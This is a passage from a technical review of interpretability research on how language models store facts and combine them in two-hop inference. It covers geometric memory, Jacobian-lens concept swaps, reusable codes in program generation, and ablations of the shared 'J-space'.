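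The first step is the hard part, because a model that works by lookups has to trace the whole path back from the far end to choose the right branch from the centre. In the strictest test, the researchers trained models only on this first step, using 75% of the paths, so no example revealed anything about the intermediate nodes. The models still chose the correct first step on branches they hadn't practised, with up to 100% accuracy, for some paths of six to ten links in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

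The explanation concerns the form in which the links are stored. In what the researchers call associative memory, each node *u* has an arbitrary code Φ(*u*), and a separate table *W* records which nodes are neighbours. In geometric memory, the arrangement of the codes itself contains the links:

$$f_{\text{assoc}}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\,\Phi(v), \qquad f_{\text{geom}}(u,v) = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

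The score *f* measures how strongly the model links *u* to *v*. Suppose learning the marriage and the birthplace has moved Russ to (1, 0.1), Hay to (0.9, 0) and Showing to (0.8, 0.1), while an unrelated city is at (0.1, 0.9). Russ then scores 0.81 with Showing but only 0.19 with the other city, although no document mentions Russ with either. In an ideal associative memory, both scores would be zero, because it stores only direct links.

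In the trained models, nodes at the two ends of a branch had more similar codes than nodes on different branches, even when the models had trained only on single links. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on the first step of some paths, it could also find the first step of others. When they froze the codes so that the model had to rely on a table, it couldn't learn to find paths. The geometry is surprising because a table memorises the links just as well and is much quicker to learn. In small examples, the table took two training steps to learn and the geometry about 100. The researchers attribute the geometry to a natural tendency of gradient descent to favour the broadest patterns in a graph, though they have analysed this only in a much simpler network.

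If language models store facts this way, they could combine them without retrieving the bridge entity. Getting from Russ to Showing by closeness wouldn't meet the strict definition, which requires a route through Hay. But it would still use two facts that never appeared together, unlike a memorised link between Russ and Showing. Failing to find Hay inside the network would therefore not be evidence that the model had remembered the answer from a document.

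This method would probably work less well for facts than it does on the star graph. Everything on a branch of the star belongs together, so knowing which nodes are close is enough to find the path. But Hay may have been born in Showing, work in Leeds and own a house in Lyon. All three cities are two links from Russ, so closeness alone doesn't identify the birthplace. The larger graphs also required training on every link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, and the evidence so far comes from symbolic tasks.

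In Zhang and colleagues' small transformers, entities with similar links in the invented world also had similar codes, at least when the researchers computed the codes from practised facts. But this similarity didn't help the ordinary model when the second fact was unpractised. Balesni and colleagues' results also show no sign of such a benefit, since Llama gave the right cities no more probability than shuffled ones.

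### Why one familiar fact can be enough

Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of an invented person's favourite programming language, but it could not find the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Much of this contrast is expected from the results with small models. When Llama learns that someone's favourite language is Scala, it can store the new fact with the person's name, in layers early enough for later layers to look up Scala's creator. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, and in general training it had probably used that fact as a second step many times, wherever a text described the language without naming it. In the birthplace test, both facts were unpractised, and ordinary transformers scored near zero in that condition even after millions of training steps.

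The same explanation would fit the gap between countries and years as bridge entities. It would also fit the results of Karmim and colleagues, who used invented biographies and found that practice helped only with the people it covered.

But Feng and colleagues' question about the mayor is a serious difficulty for the simplest version of this explanation, in which a model can use a fact as the second step only if that fact has already served as a second step in training. OLMo had only just learned that John Doe was mayor of Tokyo, yet it ranked him close to the top of about 20 candidates. Ranking candidates is easier than producing a name, but the result was far better than chance. One possible reason is that brief fine-tuning leaves copies of a new fact in many layers, while the small models trained for so long that weight decay could remove unneeded copies. Another is that general training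 had already given OLMo a representation of Tokyo that late layers could use, and practice in naming the mayors of cities that a text only described, so the new fact could be retrieved in the same way.

The unfamiliar bridge entity is therefore a more likely cause of the failure with Russ and Hay than the newness of the second fact. Tokyo appeared many times in both roles in OLMo's training data, whereas Llama was trained on only a few sentences about Hay, and nothing in them required its two internal representations of Hay to match. Familiarity isn't always sufficient, though, because the small transformers had practised many facts about their bridge entities and still couldn't use a fact they hadn't practised.

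*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) suggests that the format of a model's knowledge matters separately from its familiarity. It distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. In one example, a model learns an invented link between Paris and "crab", and the researchers test whether it extends the link to Munich. A linear probe's accuracy on the relevant facts before fine-tuning predicted success better than the model's recall of them did. Probe accuracy still predicted success after the researchers controlled for recall, relation size and subject frequency. This kind of inference follows a statistical rule rather than chaining two lookups, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

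None of this explains why Llama succeeded on only about 20% of the questions with one familiar fact, or why it did so much better in some categories than in others. If practice is the reason, success should depend on how often the familiar fact has served as a second step. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could estimate how often each fact has done so, teach the model a new first fact, and check whether it is better at using the more practised second facts.

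## Whether one internal code can serve many different inferences

If a model has learned one code for Tokyo that many lookups can use, replacing it with the code for Paris should change the model's answers about the city's mayor, language and country. To test this, researchers need a way to find a concept's code without relying on any particular question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers use the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which finds a direction for each word the model might say.

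### A direction for every word

Suppose an experimenter changes the residual-stream vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t* very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is proportional to the cause, so a table of numbers called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry tells how much one number in the final vector moves when one number in the earlier vector moves. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

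$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general meaning from its effect in one prompt. In a made-up example with ten prompts, moving the vector in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every prompt. It also raises the score of "eight" by 3, but only in the one prompt that asks about legs. The direction would look like a code for "eight" if we judged it by that prompt alone, but its average effect over all ten is 2 for "spider" and only 0.3 for "eight".

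To read a vector, the J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with this average table and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*. Ignoring normalisation, the score of a word *w* with output direction *u* is *u* · *Jh*, which equals (*J*ᵀ*u*) · *h*. The vector *v* = *J*ᵀ*u* is the J-lens direction for that word at that layer. Each word has one such direction per layer, and it can differ between layers.

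A model's vocabulary contains more words than its vectors have entries, so some mixture of J-lens directions could reproduce almost any vector. Such a mixture would reveal nothing. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at once and don't allow negative amounts:

$$h \approx \sum_{w} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ above zero}$$

The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built this way. The researchers usually set *k* to 25 or less, because a typical vector in the middle layers contains about 25 J-lens directions at above-chance strength. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and mostly show the next word in the last few. They show persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

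### A swap with numbers

A constructed case in two dimensions shows how the swap exchanges two concepts. Let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0) and the direction for "ant" (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the model's vector is *h* = (2.3, 0.4). One has to find the amounts that add up to *h*:

$$2.0 \times (1,\,0) + 0.5 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (2.3,\,0.4)$$

The vector thus contains 2.0 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Exchanging the amounts gives

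$$0.5 \times (1,\,0) + 2.0 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (1.7,\,1.6)$$

The "spider" and "ant" directions overlap, so comparing *h* with each one separately doesn't give the correct amounts. The dot product of *h* with the "ant" direction is 1.7, mostly because "spider" points partly the same way. The pseudoinverse in the swap formula corrects for this overlap.

At normal strength, the swap puts in as much "ant" as there was "spider". This is an advantage over the replacement of Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new code. Some swaps double the size of the change. In the example, this moves the vector to (1.1, 2.8), which contains 3.5 of "ant" and −1.0 of "spider". The J-space excludes negative amounts by definition, so success at double strength is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

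### Swapping the bridge entity

The researchers tested the swap on 50 two-hop questions like the one about the animal that spins webs, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For each question, they picked a random replacement from the same category as the bridge entity and made the swap at every position in the prompt. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

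Those rates are high, given that damaging the vector would rarely be enough to produce a pass. The J-lens directions also come from ordinary text rather than two-hop questions, so they were not fitted to the answers.

If the bridge entity's code already contained a trace of the answer, swapping the entity and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the entity took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%. This comparison used only successful trials, and a median allows for exceptions, but the difference makes a trace of the answer an unlikely explanation for most of those successes.

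One objection is that the J-lens selects influential directions in the first place, so the researchers also built a code for each bridge entity without it. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all entities. They split this code into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of the code's variance, and a remainder.

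| What the researchers swapped (90 two-hop prompts) | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the independent code inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The small part produced most of the effect. The remainder produced some, but nearly all of that disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new entity back into the J-space. This is good evidence that the lookups read the small part of the code.

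In 30% of trials on the two larger models, the swap didn't produce the matching answer. Shortcuts could account for some of these failures. If a model has both a route through the bridge entity and a direct one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for Dallas and Austin, the direct route can keep the old answer ranked first after the swap. The J-lens directions may also not match how the model encodes some concepts. The 70% success rate therefore shows that changing the shared code is often enough to produce the matching answer for questions of this kind, but it doesn't measure what share of two-hop answers rely on that code.

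#### Codes that cross languages and guide plans

In one example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the output changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese for "long". Evidently, the part of the network that produces Chinese words can work from the same code that represents an English word. The J-lens also showed the word "Chinese", which may be how the model keeps track of which language to answer in.

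Swaps can also change what the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. Looking up a leg count, translating a word and preparing a rhyme are different operations, but swapping the same kind of code changed the result of each.

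However, these are single examples, each about a different concept. A network that used one code for "spider" to infer leg counts and another to infer habitats could still pass every test so far.

### One country, many questions

The more direct test keeps the concept fixed and varies the question. The researchers wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", then made the same swap inside the model each time, replacing its representation of France with that of China. The model gave China's capital, language and continent, as expected if different inferences use the same internal code. However, one J-lens direction could still cover several copies of the country's representation.

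A repeat of the test used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four functions, such as naming a country's capital, making 16 in all. Four items per category gave 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 16 × 12 = 192 trials. The model's top answer fitted the new item in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was made at double strength.

The total combines categories with very different results. Countries did best, and number words did poorly. Only 48 trials involved countries, so even if all of these succeeded at normal strength, at least 28 of the other 144 did too. The effect therefore extends beyond countries, but it is much less reliable elsewhere. The number 16 also overstates the test's breadth, because each code was tested with only four functions. The test provides little evidence about whether the code for France would work for a hundred kinds of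 question, or whether the model uses any of the same machinery for countries and months.

#### Why number words fail

The swap's success depended on how strongly the original item was present beforehand. The researchers measured this by the average cosine similarity between the residual stream and the item's J-lens direction, which they call workspace loading. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

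This is unsurprising, because the swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a vector. Exchanging 2.0 of "France" with almost no "China" changes the vector a great deal, but exchanging 0.1 of "seven" with 0.05 of "three" barely changes it. In the second case, the later lookups receive nearly the same vector as before, so their unchanged answer doesn't show how they would respond to a different number. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the intervention wasn't really carried out, and they shouldn't count for or against a shared code.

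The loading may have been low because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its working code for a number doesn't match the J-lens direction for the number's name. In one arithmetic problem given to Opus 4.5, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer 49 came top only in the final layers. Further interventions confirmed that these depths mattered for the result. Since the model sometimes holds numbers in this form, the low loading is less likely to mean that it always computes with them elsewhere.

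#### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that a single token expresses. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The name "Stevie Wonder" would be split in the same way. The researchers have a preliminary method for longer names but think it needs improvement. Some abstract concepts may also be spread over so many words that no short list captures them, even if each has one clear direction in the model.

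This limitation matters for separately learned facts. Strings usually get their own token because they are common in text, so the concepts that the J-lens covers best, such as France or spiders, have appeared many times in the model's training text, both as answers and as starting points. Researchers who teach a model about invented people usually give them names that span several tokens. The swaps are good evidence that familiar concepts have shared codes, but they leave open whether a newly learned person gets one.

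In the 16-function test, the prompt names France, so the model doesn't have to infer it, whereas in the two-hop swaps the model must infer the spider, which the prompt never mentions. Both tests use the same J-lens directions, however the model arrived at the concept. Together, they support the claim that later lookups can use the same code whether it comes from a word in the prompt or from a step of inference.

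### How widely the weights connect to the code

The swaps show what happens when the code changes. The model's weights offer a separate kind of evidence, because a code that many parts of the network read should have unusually strong connections to them. For a direction *v* at one layer, the researchers measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to it:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\mathrm{FF}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\text{median of } \|\mathrm{FF}_{\ell+1}(r)\| \text{ over random directions } r}$$

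A gain of 1 means that the block responds to *v* no more strongly than to a random direction. The gain of J-lens directions is near 1 in the early layers, peaks at about 10 in the middle layers, and falls again near the output. The directions in which single feed-forward neurons write have a gain near 1 in every layer. A further analysis found that directions close to the J-space connect to more neurons, and more strongly, than other directions do. The number of neurons matters because a single very sensitive component could also produce a high gain.

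Attention has to carry the code from one position to another. The researchers looked for heads that amplify J-lens directions and also copy them faithfully, so that "France" arrives as "France". The best 1% of heads stood out clearly. As a control, the researchers rotated all the J-lens directions together, which preserves the angles between them, and found no comparable set of heads. When they switched off the best heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The model's next-word prediction changed at just 5% of positions.

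A high gain is partly expected, because a direction that had no effect on the next block would be less likely to affect the output. The measure also feeds each direction into a block alone, whereas a real vector contains many things at once. The heads are stronger evidence, because a head could influence the output without keeping 2,000 directions distinct as it moves them. Some directions that the researchers found with another method, sparse autoencoders, had an even higher gain early in the middle range. The researchers take this as a sign that single words only approximate the codes the network uses.

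### From an active concept to a fact

The whole network may be able to read a code, but the code doesn't contain the facts linked to it. "Hay" may be active while the model works on the question about Russ's spouse, but the link between Hay and Showing is in the weights. The J-lens doesn't show how the network stores or retrieves that link.

A list of active words also doesn't show how the words are related. This may not matter much for the question about Russ, because only one person's name has to be active and the word "born" can select the right property, just as "capital" and "Texas" together led to "Austin". It would matter for "Who is older, Russ's spouse or Mercer's spouse?" If the J-lens showed "Russ", "Mercer", "Hay" and "Lee" at one position, Russ could be married to Hay and Mercer to Lee, or Russ to Lee and Mercer to Hay. The model could distinguish the couples by representing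 them at different positions in the text, or by marking them in parts of the vector that the J-lens doesn't read.

There is some evidence that an item can have a widely readable code and still have other codes elsewhere in the same prompt that the model can't use to answer explicit questions. Bogdan and Lindsey, cited by the Anthropic researchers, found that models represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another once it has moved on. When asked directly, the models could use the information only in the first format. This fits the mismatch view, although here the format depends on whether the text is still discussing the person, not on whether the person was an answer or a starting point in training.

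### Functions and languages in computer code

Programming offers a stricter test of whether a model can recombine parts, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, divide a programming task into what the program computes, the language, and the strategy (a loop or a function that calls itself). They propose that the model's internal state *Z* is approximately a sum with one term for each:

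$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(\text{function}) + Z_L(\text{language}) + Z_S(\text{strategy})$$

If this is right, the difference between a model's internal representations of "sum the digits" and "multiply the digits" should be the same in every programming language. One could measure that difference in Rust and Haskell, add it to the model's representation of a prompt about summing digits in Java, and get a Java program that multiplies them.

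The researchers needed a place to make such a change, so they ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction. After the model had processed the prompt, they blocked its access to the words that described the task, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the formatting instruction. They screened 26 models on 31 tasks in ten languages. The best coding models could still solve many of the tasks, and the researchers used the top three in the main experiments: two of Google's Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. They also added RWKV-7, a recurrent network, and used Pythia as a control because it has had little training on code.

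They estimated each change by averaging over a set Λ of languages that leaves out the one under test:

$$\Delta_F = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\Big[\bar{Z}(\text{new function},\lambda) - \bar{Z}(\text{old function},\lambda)\Big]$$

They estimated changes of language in the same way, by averaging over functions. Three tests used these changes:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add | Correct result |
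|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Sum the digits, in Java | The change from sum to product | A digit product in Java |
| Installation | Java, but no function | The function "digit product" | A digit product in Java |
| Composition | Neither a function nor a language | "Digit product" and "Haskell", estimated separately | A digit product in Haskell |

All the code-trained models could do this. Changes estimated from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of changes estimated in the language under test. Composing a function with a language also worked well, but adding a strategy as a third part was considerably harder. The same interventions had no comparable effect in Pythia, so they don't work on just any network.

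The composition test produced the most impressive of these results, because the prompt contains neither part and the researchers obtained the internal code for the function without any example in the target language. But the test was small, with 36 trials per condition, or 72 where strategy was involved, and all four functions were simple operations on the digits of a number. The prompts that supplied the changes also used exactly the same wording as the prompts that received them, which Christensen and colleagues think probably raised the success rate.

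In a further test on the larger Gemma model, the difference between its states for summing digits and for summing their squares was added to its states for two other functions. At moderate strength, this changed "product" into "product of squares" and "maximum" into "maximum of squares", while a random change of the same size did not. The model had thus encoded squaring in a way that also applied to operations other than summing.

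#### Traces of where a code came from

The sum of separate terms is only an approximation. When the researchers took the internal code for a loop from a Haskell prompt and added it to a Java one, the model wrote valid Java in a style that resembled Haskell, instead of the ordinary Java loop it wrote when the prompt asked for one. The internal code for the loop had evidently kept some information about Haskell.

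A related problem arose with unfamiliar functions. The researchers invented one that adds up a number's digits and then adds the number of digits. They showed a model a program for it in one language, copied the stored state into a prompt without the example, and asked for the program in another language. This worked in 42 of 50 cases on the larger Gemma model. But when they first averaged the states over several source languages, the model dropped the extra step and wrote a plain digit sum in all ten target languages. Apparently only the familiar part of the function was encoded the same way in every language. The other three models handled the averaged state for this function well.

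The researchers also ran a fine-tuning experiment that was closer to the case of separately learned facts. They taught models a function with nine examples, all in Python, and then asked for it in nine other languages. One function, given the invented name "vantril", counts the distinct digits in a number. The capable models could write each new function in more than one language they hadn't practised it in, while Pythia could write it only in Python. This is like teaching Llama 3 8B that someone's favourite language is Scala and relying on what it already knew about Scala. The new function was easy to connect to what the models already knew, and they had probably already learned to count distinct digits under another description.

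In programming tasks, the function and the language are independent, so the model can use both at once, whereas two-hop questions have a sequential structure. The programming results are strong evidence that a model can combine reusable codes, but they don't show that it can use the result of one step as the starting point for another.

#### What a failed intervention means

To find out how such codes might arise, Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial version of the problem. Three "functions" produced different patterns of symbols, and eight "languages" determined how the symbols appeared as tokens. The languages shared most tokens, but some tokens belonged to only one language. The team trained transformers to predict the next token, with only the tokens as input.

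A shared code saves space here for the same reason as in the counting argument. Suppose representing a function takes ten dimensions and representing each of 20 languages takes five. A separate copy of the function for each language would need 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions in total, while one shared copy would need 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

In one version of the transformer, attention reached back only eight tokens at each layer, while in the other it covered the whole text. Both versions came within 0.001 nats of the best possible prediction loss (a nat is a unit of information slightly larger than a bit). The composition test succeeded 99% of the time in the first version and 9% in the second.

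The two networks predicted equally well, so good predictions don't guarantee a reusable code at any particular place. The network with the short view had to pass information about the task from token to token, which left a code where the researchers were looking. The other network could look back at the original tokens at any point. When the researchers blocked its view of the description, it passed only 8% of the tests even with the correct prompt and no intervention, because it had stored hardly anything at the place they were trying to change.

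Christensen and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a failed intervention that a model has no reusable code. They found the same difficulty in Mistral-Small-3.2, a capable open model, where the changes that had worked in Gemma and Qwen largely failed. When the model had access to the description, it followed the description instead of the change, and when it didn't, it wrote much worse programs. Its codes may be in the description, in the program as the model writes it, or spread over several places.

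Similarly, if swapping two number words with the J-lens has no effect, the model may still have a shared code for numbers that lies in other directions. But if every failure could be explained this way, no experiment could count against the common-format view. The view is testable only when researchers can say in advance where the code should be, as workspace loading lets them do for the J-lens swaps.

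### Carrying results back to an earlier layer

The J-lens gives each word a different direction at each layer. A list of word amounts, such as 2.0 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", therefore has a meaning at every layer, and one can turn the list back into a vector using that layer's directions. This suggests a solution to the ordering problem. Biran and colleagues had moved whole vectors from late layers to early ones without translating them, whereas *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) moved only the amounts.

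Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 36 layers. They added eight extra positions after the question, which they call carriers. At layer 28, they described the vector at each carrier as a mixture of J-lens directions with no negative amounts. They then rebuilt that mixture from the directions of layer 12 and ran layers 13 to 28 again. If *A* stands for the amounts, *D* for the directions at layer 12, *B* for the carriers' original vectors and *F* for the layers in between, one cycle is

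$$A_{\text{next}} = \Phi_{28}\big(F(B + g \odot DA)\big)$$

Here Φ extracts the amounts at layer 28, and *g* controls how strongly the previous result enters the next cycle. The model repeats the cycle up to eight times without having to turn the intermediate result into a sentence, and stops early if the amounts have settled. It then writes its answer.

The method works only if translation between layers preserves the amounts. If a late layer's 2.0 of "spider" came back from an early layer as 0.3 of "spider" and some of "web", each cycle would add errors. Wu and colleagues prove that the total error stays small if each layer can recover the amounts accurately, but the evidence that real models meet this condition comes from the benchmark results, not the proof.

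The most relevant experiment compared ways of carrying information between cycles. Scores were averaged over two sets of maths problems, a programming test and a test of finding paths through a network of statements. The version that used the model's existing J-space scored 53.9. Replacing it with a latent state learned for the purpose lowered the score to 50.9, and learning a new translation between the layers gave 51.5. When the carriers couldn't read the previous result at all, the score was 49.5. The directions that the model had developed in ordinary training worked better as an internal format than ones trained specifically for the task.

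This three-point advantage deserves some caution. It comes from one fairly small model, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. One of the maths tests, the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer per run moves the four-test average by 0.8 points. The score of 53.9 also corresponds to the version in which the researchers trained the carriers and *g*, not to the pretrained J-space alone. The version without this training averaged 47.9 on a wider set of eight tests. That was ahead of written chain of thought (45.8) but barely ahead of the best rival method for reasoning without text (47.5), and these averages varied by about a point between runs.

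The model may also need more practice with a learned format than the researchers gave it before that format can match one it has used throughout its training. If so, the comparison reflects how easy the J-space is to use more than how good a format it is.

J-CoT provides evidence that an early layer can use a late layer's results if they are first translated into the early layer's own directions. The swaps could test readability across layers only from earlier layers to later ones. An ordinary transformer has no connection from late layers back to early ones within a forward pass, so the method adds an ability that the model didn't have. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the amounts stand for the steps of an argument, and they don't claim that "spider" in the carried state means a spider. Their benchmarks also don't separate combining stored facts from the other skills that maths and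 programming require.

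## Whether flexible inference fails without a shared code

A successful swap doesn't show that the model needed the shared code, since the model may have another route to the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did from Dallas to Austin. The strong version of the common-format view also predicts that if researchers remove the shared code, flexible inference should fail while routine tasks survive. The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Anthropic's researchers tried several ways of disabling the J-space.

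### Two parts of one code

The researchers split each bridge entity's code into a small part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the small part for another entity's changed 61% of two-hop answers to match the new entity. Swapping the rest changed 28%, but only 6% when they also held the J-space at its original values.

The drop from 28% to 6% doesn't establish that the J-space is necessary, because holding it at its original values both stops later layers from writing the new entity into it and keeps the old entity there. Suppose the original bridge entity is China and the researchers swap in France. The J-space still contains China at full strength, in the format that later lookups normally read. This conflicts with the rest of the code, which now contains France, and the lookups follow the J-space. A fairer test of necessity would set the amounts of both countries in the J-space to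 zero and check whether the rest of the code could still produce the answer for France.

The researchers used the same design to test what the model needs to name a concept. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Swapping the J-lens directions put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space part of an independently built code did so in 59%, although that part held only 6% to 7% of the code's variance. Swapping the rest of the code did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space at its original values. All the changes were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

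The naming result is less surprising than the two-hop result, because the J-lens identifies directions that dispose the model to say a word. The rest of the code had a larger effect on two-hop answers (28%) than on naming (5%), though the two tests used different criteria for success. Some lookups may use parts of the code that the J-lens misses, which could explain the difference.

### The same information in different tasks

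If the J-space matters only for flexible inference, the model should be able to use a piece of information without it in some tasks. The Anthropic researchers tested this on eight passages with swaps such as "Spanish" for "French". Answers to questions about the language followed the swap in essentially every trial, but the swaps had little effect on how the model continued a passage or on whether it noticed a sentence in another language.

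The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the passage was unchanged. The model could continue in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words in the passage, without any internal label for the language. The test shows that continuation can use information from outside the J-space, but that information may simply be the last few words of the passage.

Their next experiment used the number of characters already on a line. A model must track this number roughly to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, but it rarely has to state it. The researchers showed Claude eleven passages and gave it one of three tasks: continue the text, say how long a line was, or give the first letter of that number.

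In one example, Claude broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the length, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter, it answered "F" for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more positions, although Claude never output a number. The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The stated length changed to "65" and the first letter to "S", but the line break stayed where it was.

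Claude broke the lines correctly even though the J-lens detected no number at all. This is better evidence than the unchanged line break, because there was hardly any "forty-six" to exchange when Claude was only continuing the text. Claude must have represented the width in some other form, which it could convert into a number when a question required one.

The first-letter question is also a small two-step inference, since Claude has to find the count before it can spell it. The successful swap helps explain why number words did so badly in the test with 16 functions. The numbers in that test were only weakly present in the J-space, whereas here the question brought the count into the J-space.

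A question can also determine whether a grammatical label enters the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage that led up to an adjective, and Claude followed the grammar whichever question they asked. When they asked only for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

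In their commentary on the work, Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment in which the researchers gave Claude a passage that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They told Claude either to name the concept or to name something else from the same category. Removing the concept's J-lens direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made it say the word about five times as often when told to name something else. Removing the direction from the later layers made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. Whether a model needs its code for France therefore depends on the task and on the layers.

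### Removing the strongest directions

Each of those experiments altered one concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. For a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, whatever those directions stood for. To remove a direction *v* from a vector *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

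In the constructed example with two dimensions, "spider" was (1, 0), "ant" was (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (2.3, 0.4) contained 2.0 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Removing the "spider" direction leaves (0, 0.4). This also removes some of the "ant" component, because the two directions overlap. Measured along the "ant" direction, that component falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Removing ten directions at once can therefore weaken related concepts that were not among the ten.

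The researchers made one exception, leaving a word's direction in place if the word was among the ten most likely next words when the model ran undisturbed. Removing those directions might simply have stopped the model from saying an answer it had already worked out. The researchers tested three strengths, which differed in how many layers the ablation covered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly, but almost none under the heaviest ablation. At most positions, its predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, Claude had often inferred something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, it still wrote a plausible but more generic next word.

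The researchers then ran 14 tests. In the table, "severe" means that Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an unablated Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model.

| Test | What the model has to produce | Effect of the heaviest ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | One of the options given | Little or none |
| Odd one out | One of the items given | Little or none |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Words from the passage | Little or none |
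| Sentiment | A label | Little or none |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | A label | Little or none |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | A remembered name or phrase | Severe |
| Two-hop questions | A remembered answer | Severe |
| Analogies | The missing item | Severe |
| Caesar cipher | The decoded text | Severe |
| Translation | New text | Severe |
| Summaries | New text | Severe |
| Sonnets | New text | Severe |
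| School maths (GSM8K), answered directly | A number | Larger loss |
| School maths (GSM8K), with written steps | A worked solution | Much smaller loss |

The researchers conclude that without the J-space, Claude can still classify text and copy from it, but can no longer infer something abstract from the context and use it to answer. They think written steps help because the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

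### From damage to necessity

If an ablation ruins two-hop answers, those answers may depend on what the researchers removed, or the ablation may have damaged something else. The five tests with little or no loss rule out complete breakdown, but not damage that affects only harder tasks or longer answers.

The usual control is to remove random directions instead, and the researchers did this for the medium range of layers. A control for the widest range would be more useful, because two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero there. Random directions are also a weak control, since ten of them in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only about 0.24% of a vector's squared length, while the 25 or so active J-lens directions can account for up to 10% of the variance. Unless a control removes a similar amount, it mostly shows that a tiny change does little harm. A stricter control would remove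 ten equally strong directions from outside the J-space.

Another experiment, on how Claude describes experiences, did use control changes of matching size, and these had little effect. But removing more directions, or removing them from later layers, tended to make the answers incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became less coherent before the ablation had any other noticeable effect. Some of the losses in translation, summaries and sonnets could therefore come from a general difficulty in writing coherent text.

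#### Recalling one fact or combining two

The most puzzling result is that the ablation greatly reduced performance on TriviaQA but hardly affected MMLU, though both test factual knowledge. Many TriviaQA questions need only one fact, and the researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space. The ablation also impaired translation, though models have presumably had a great deal of training in it.

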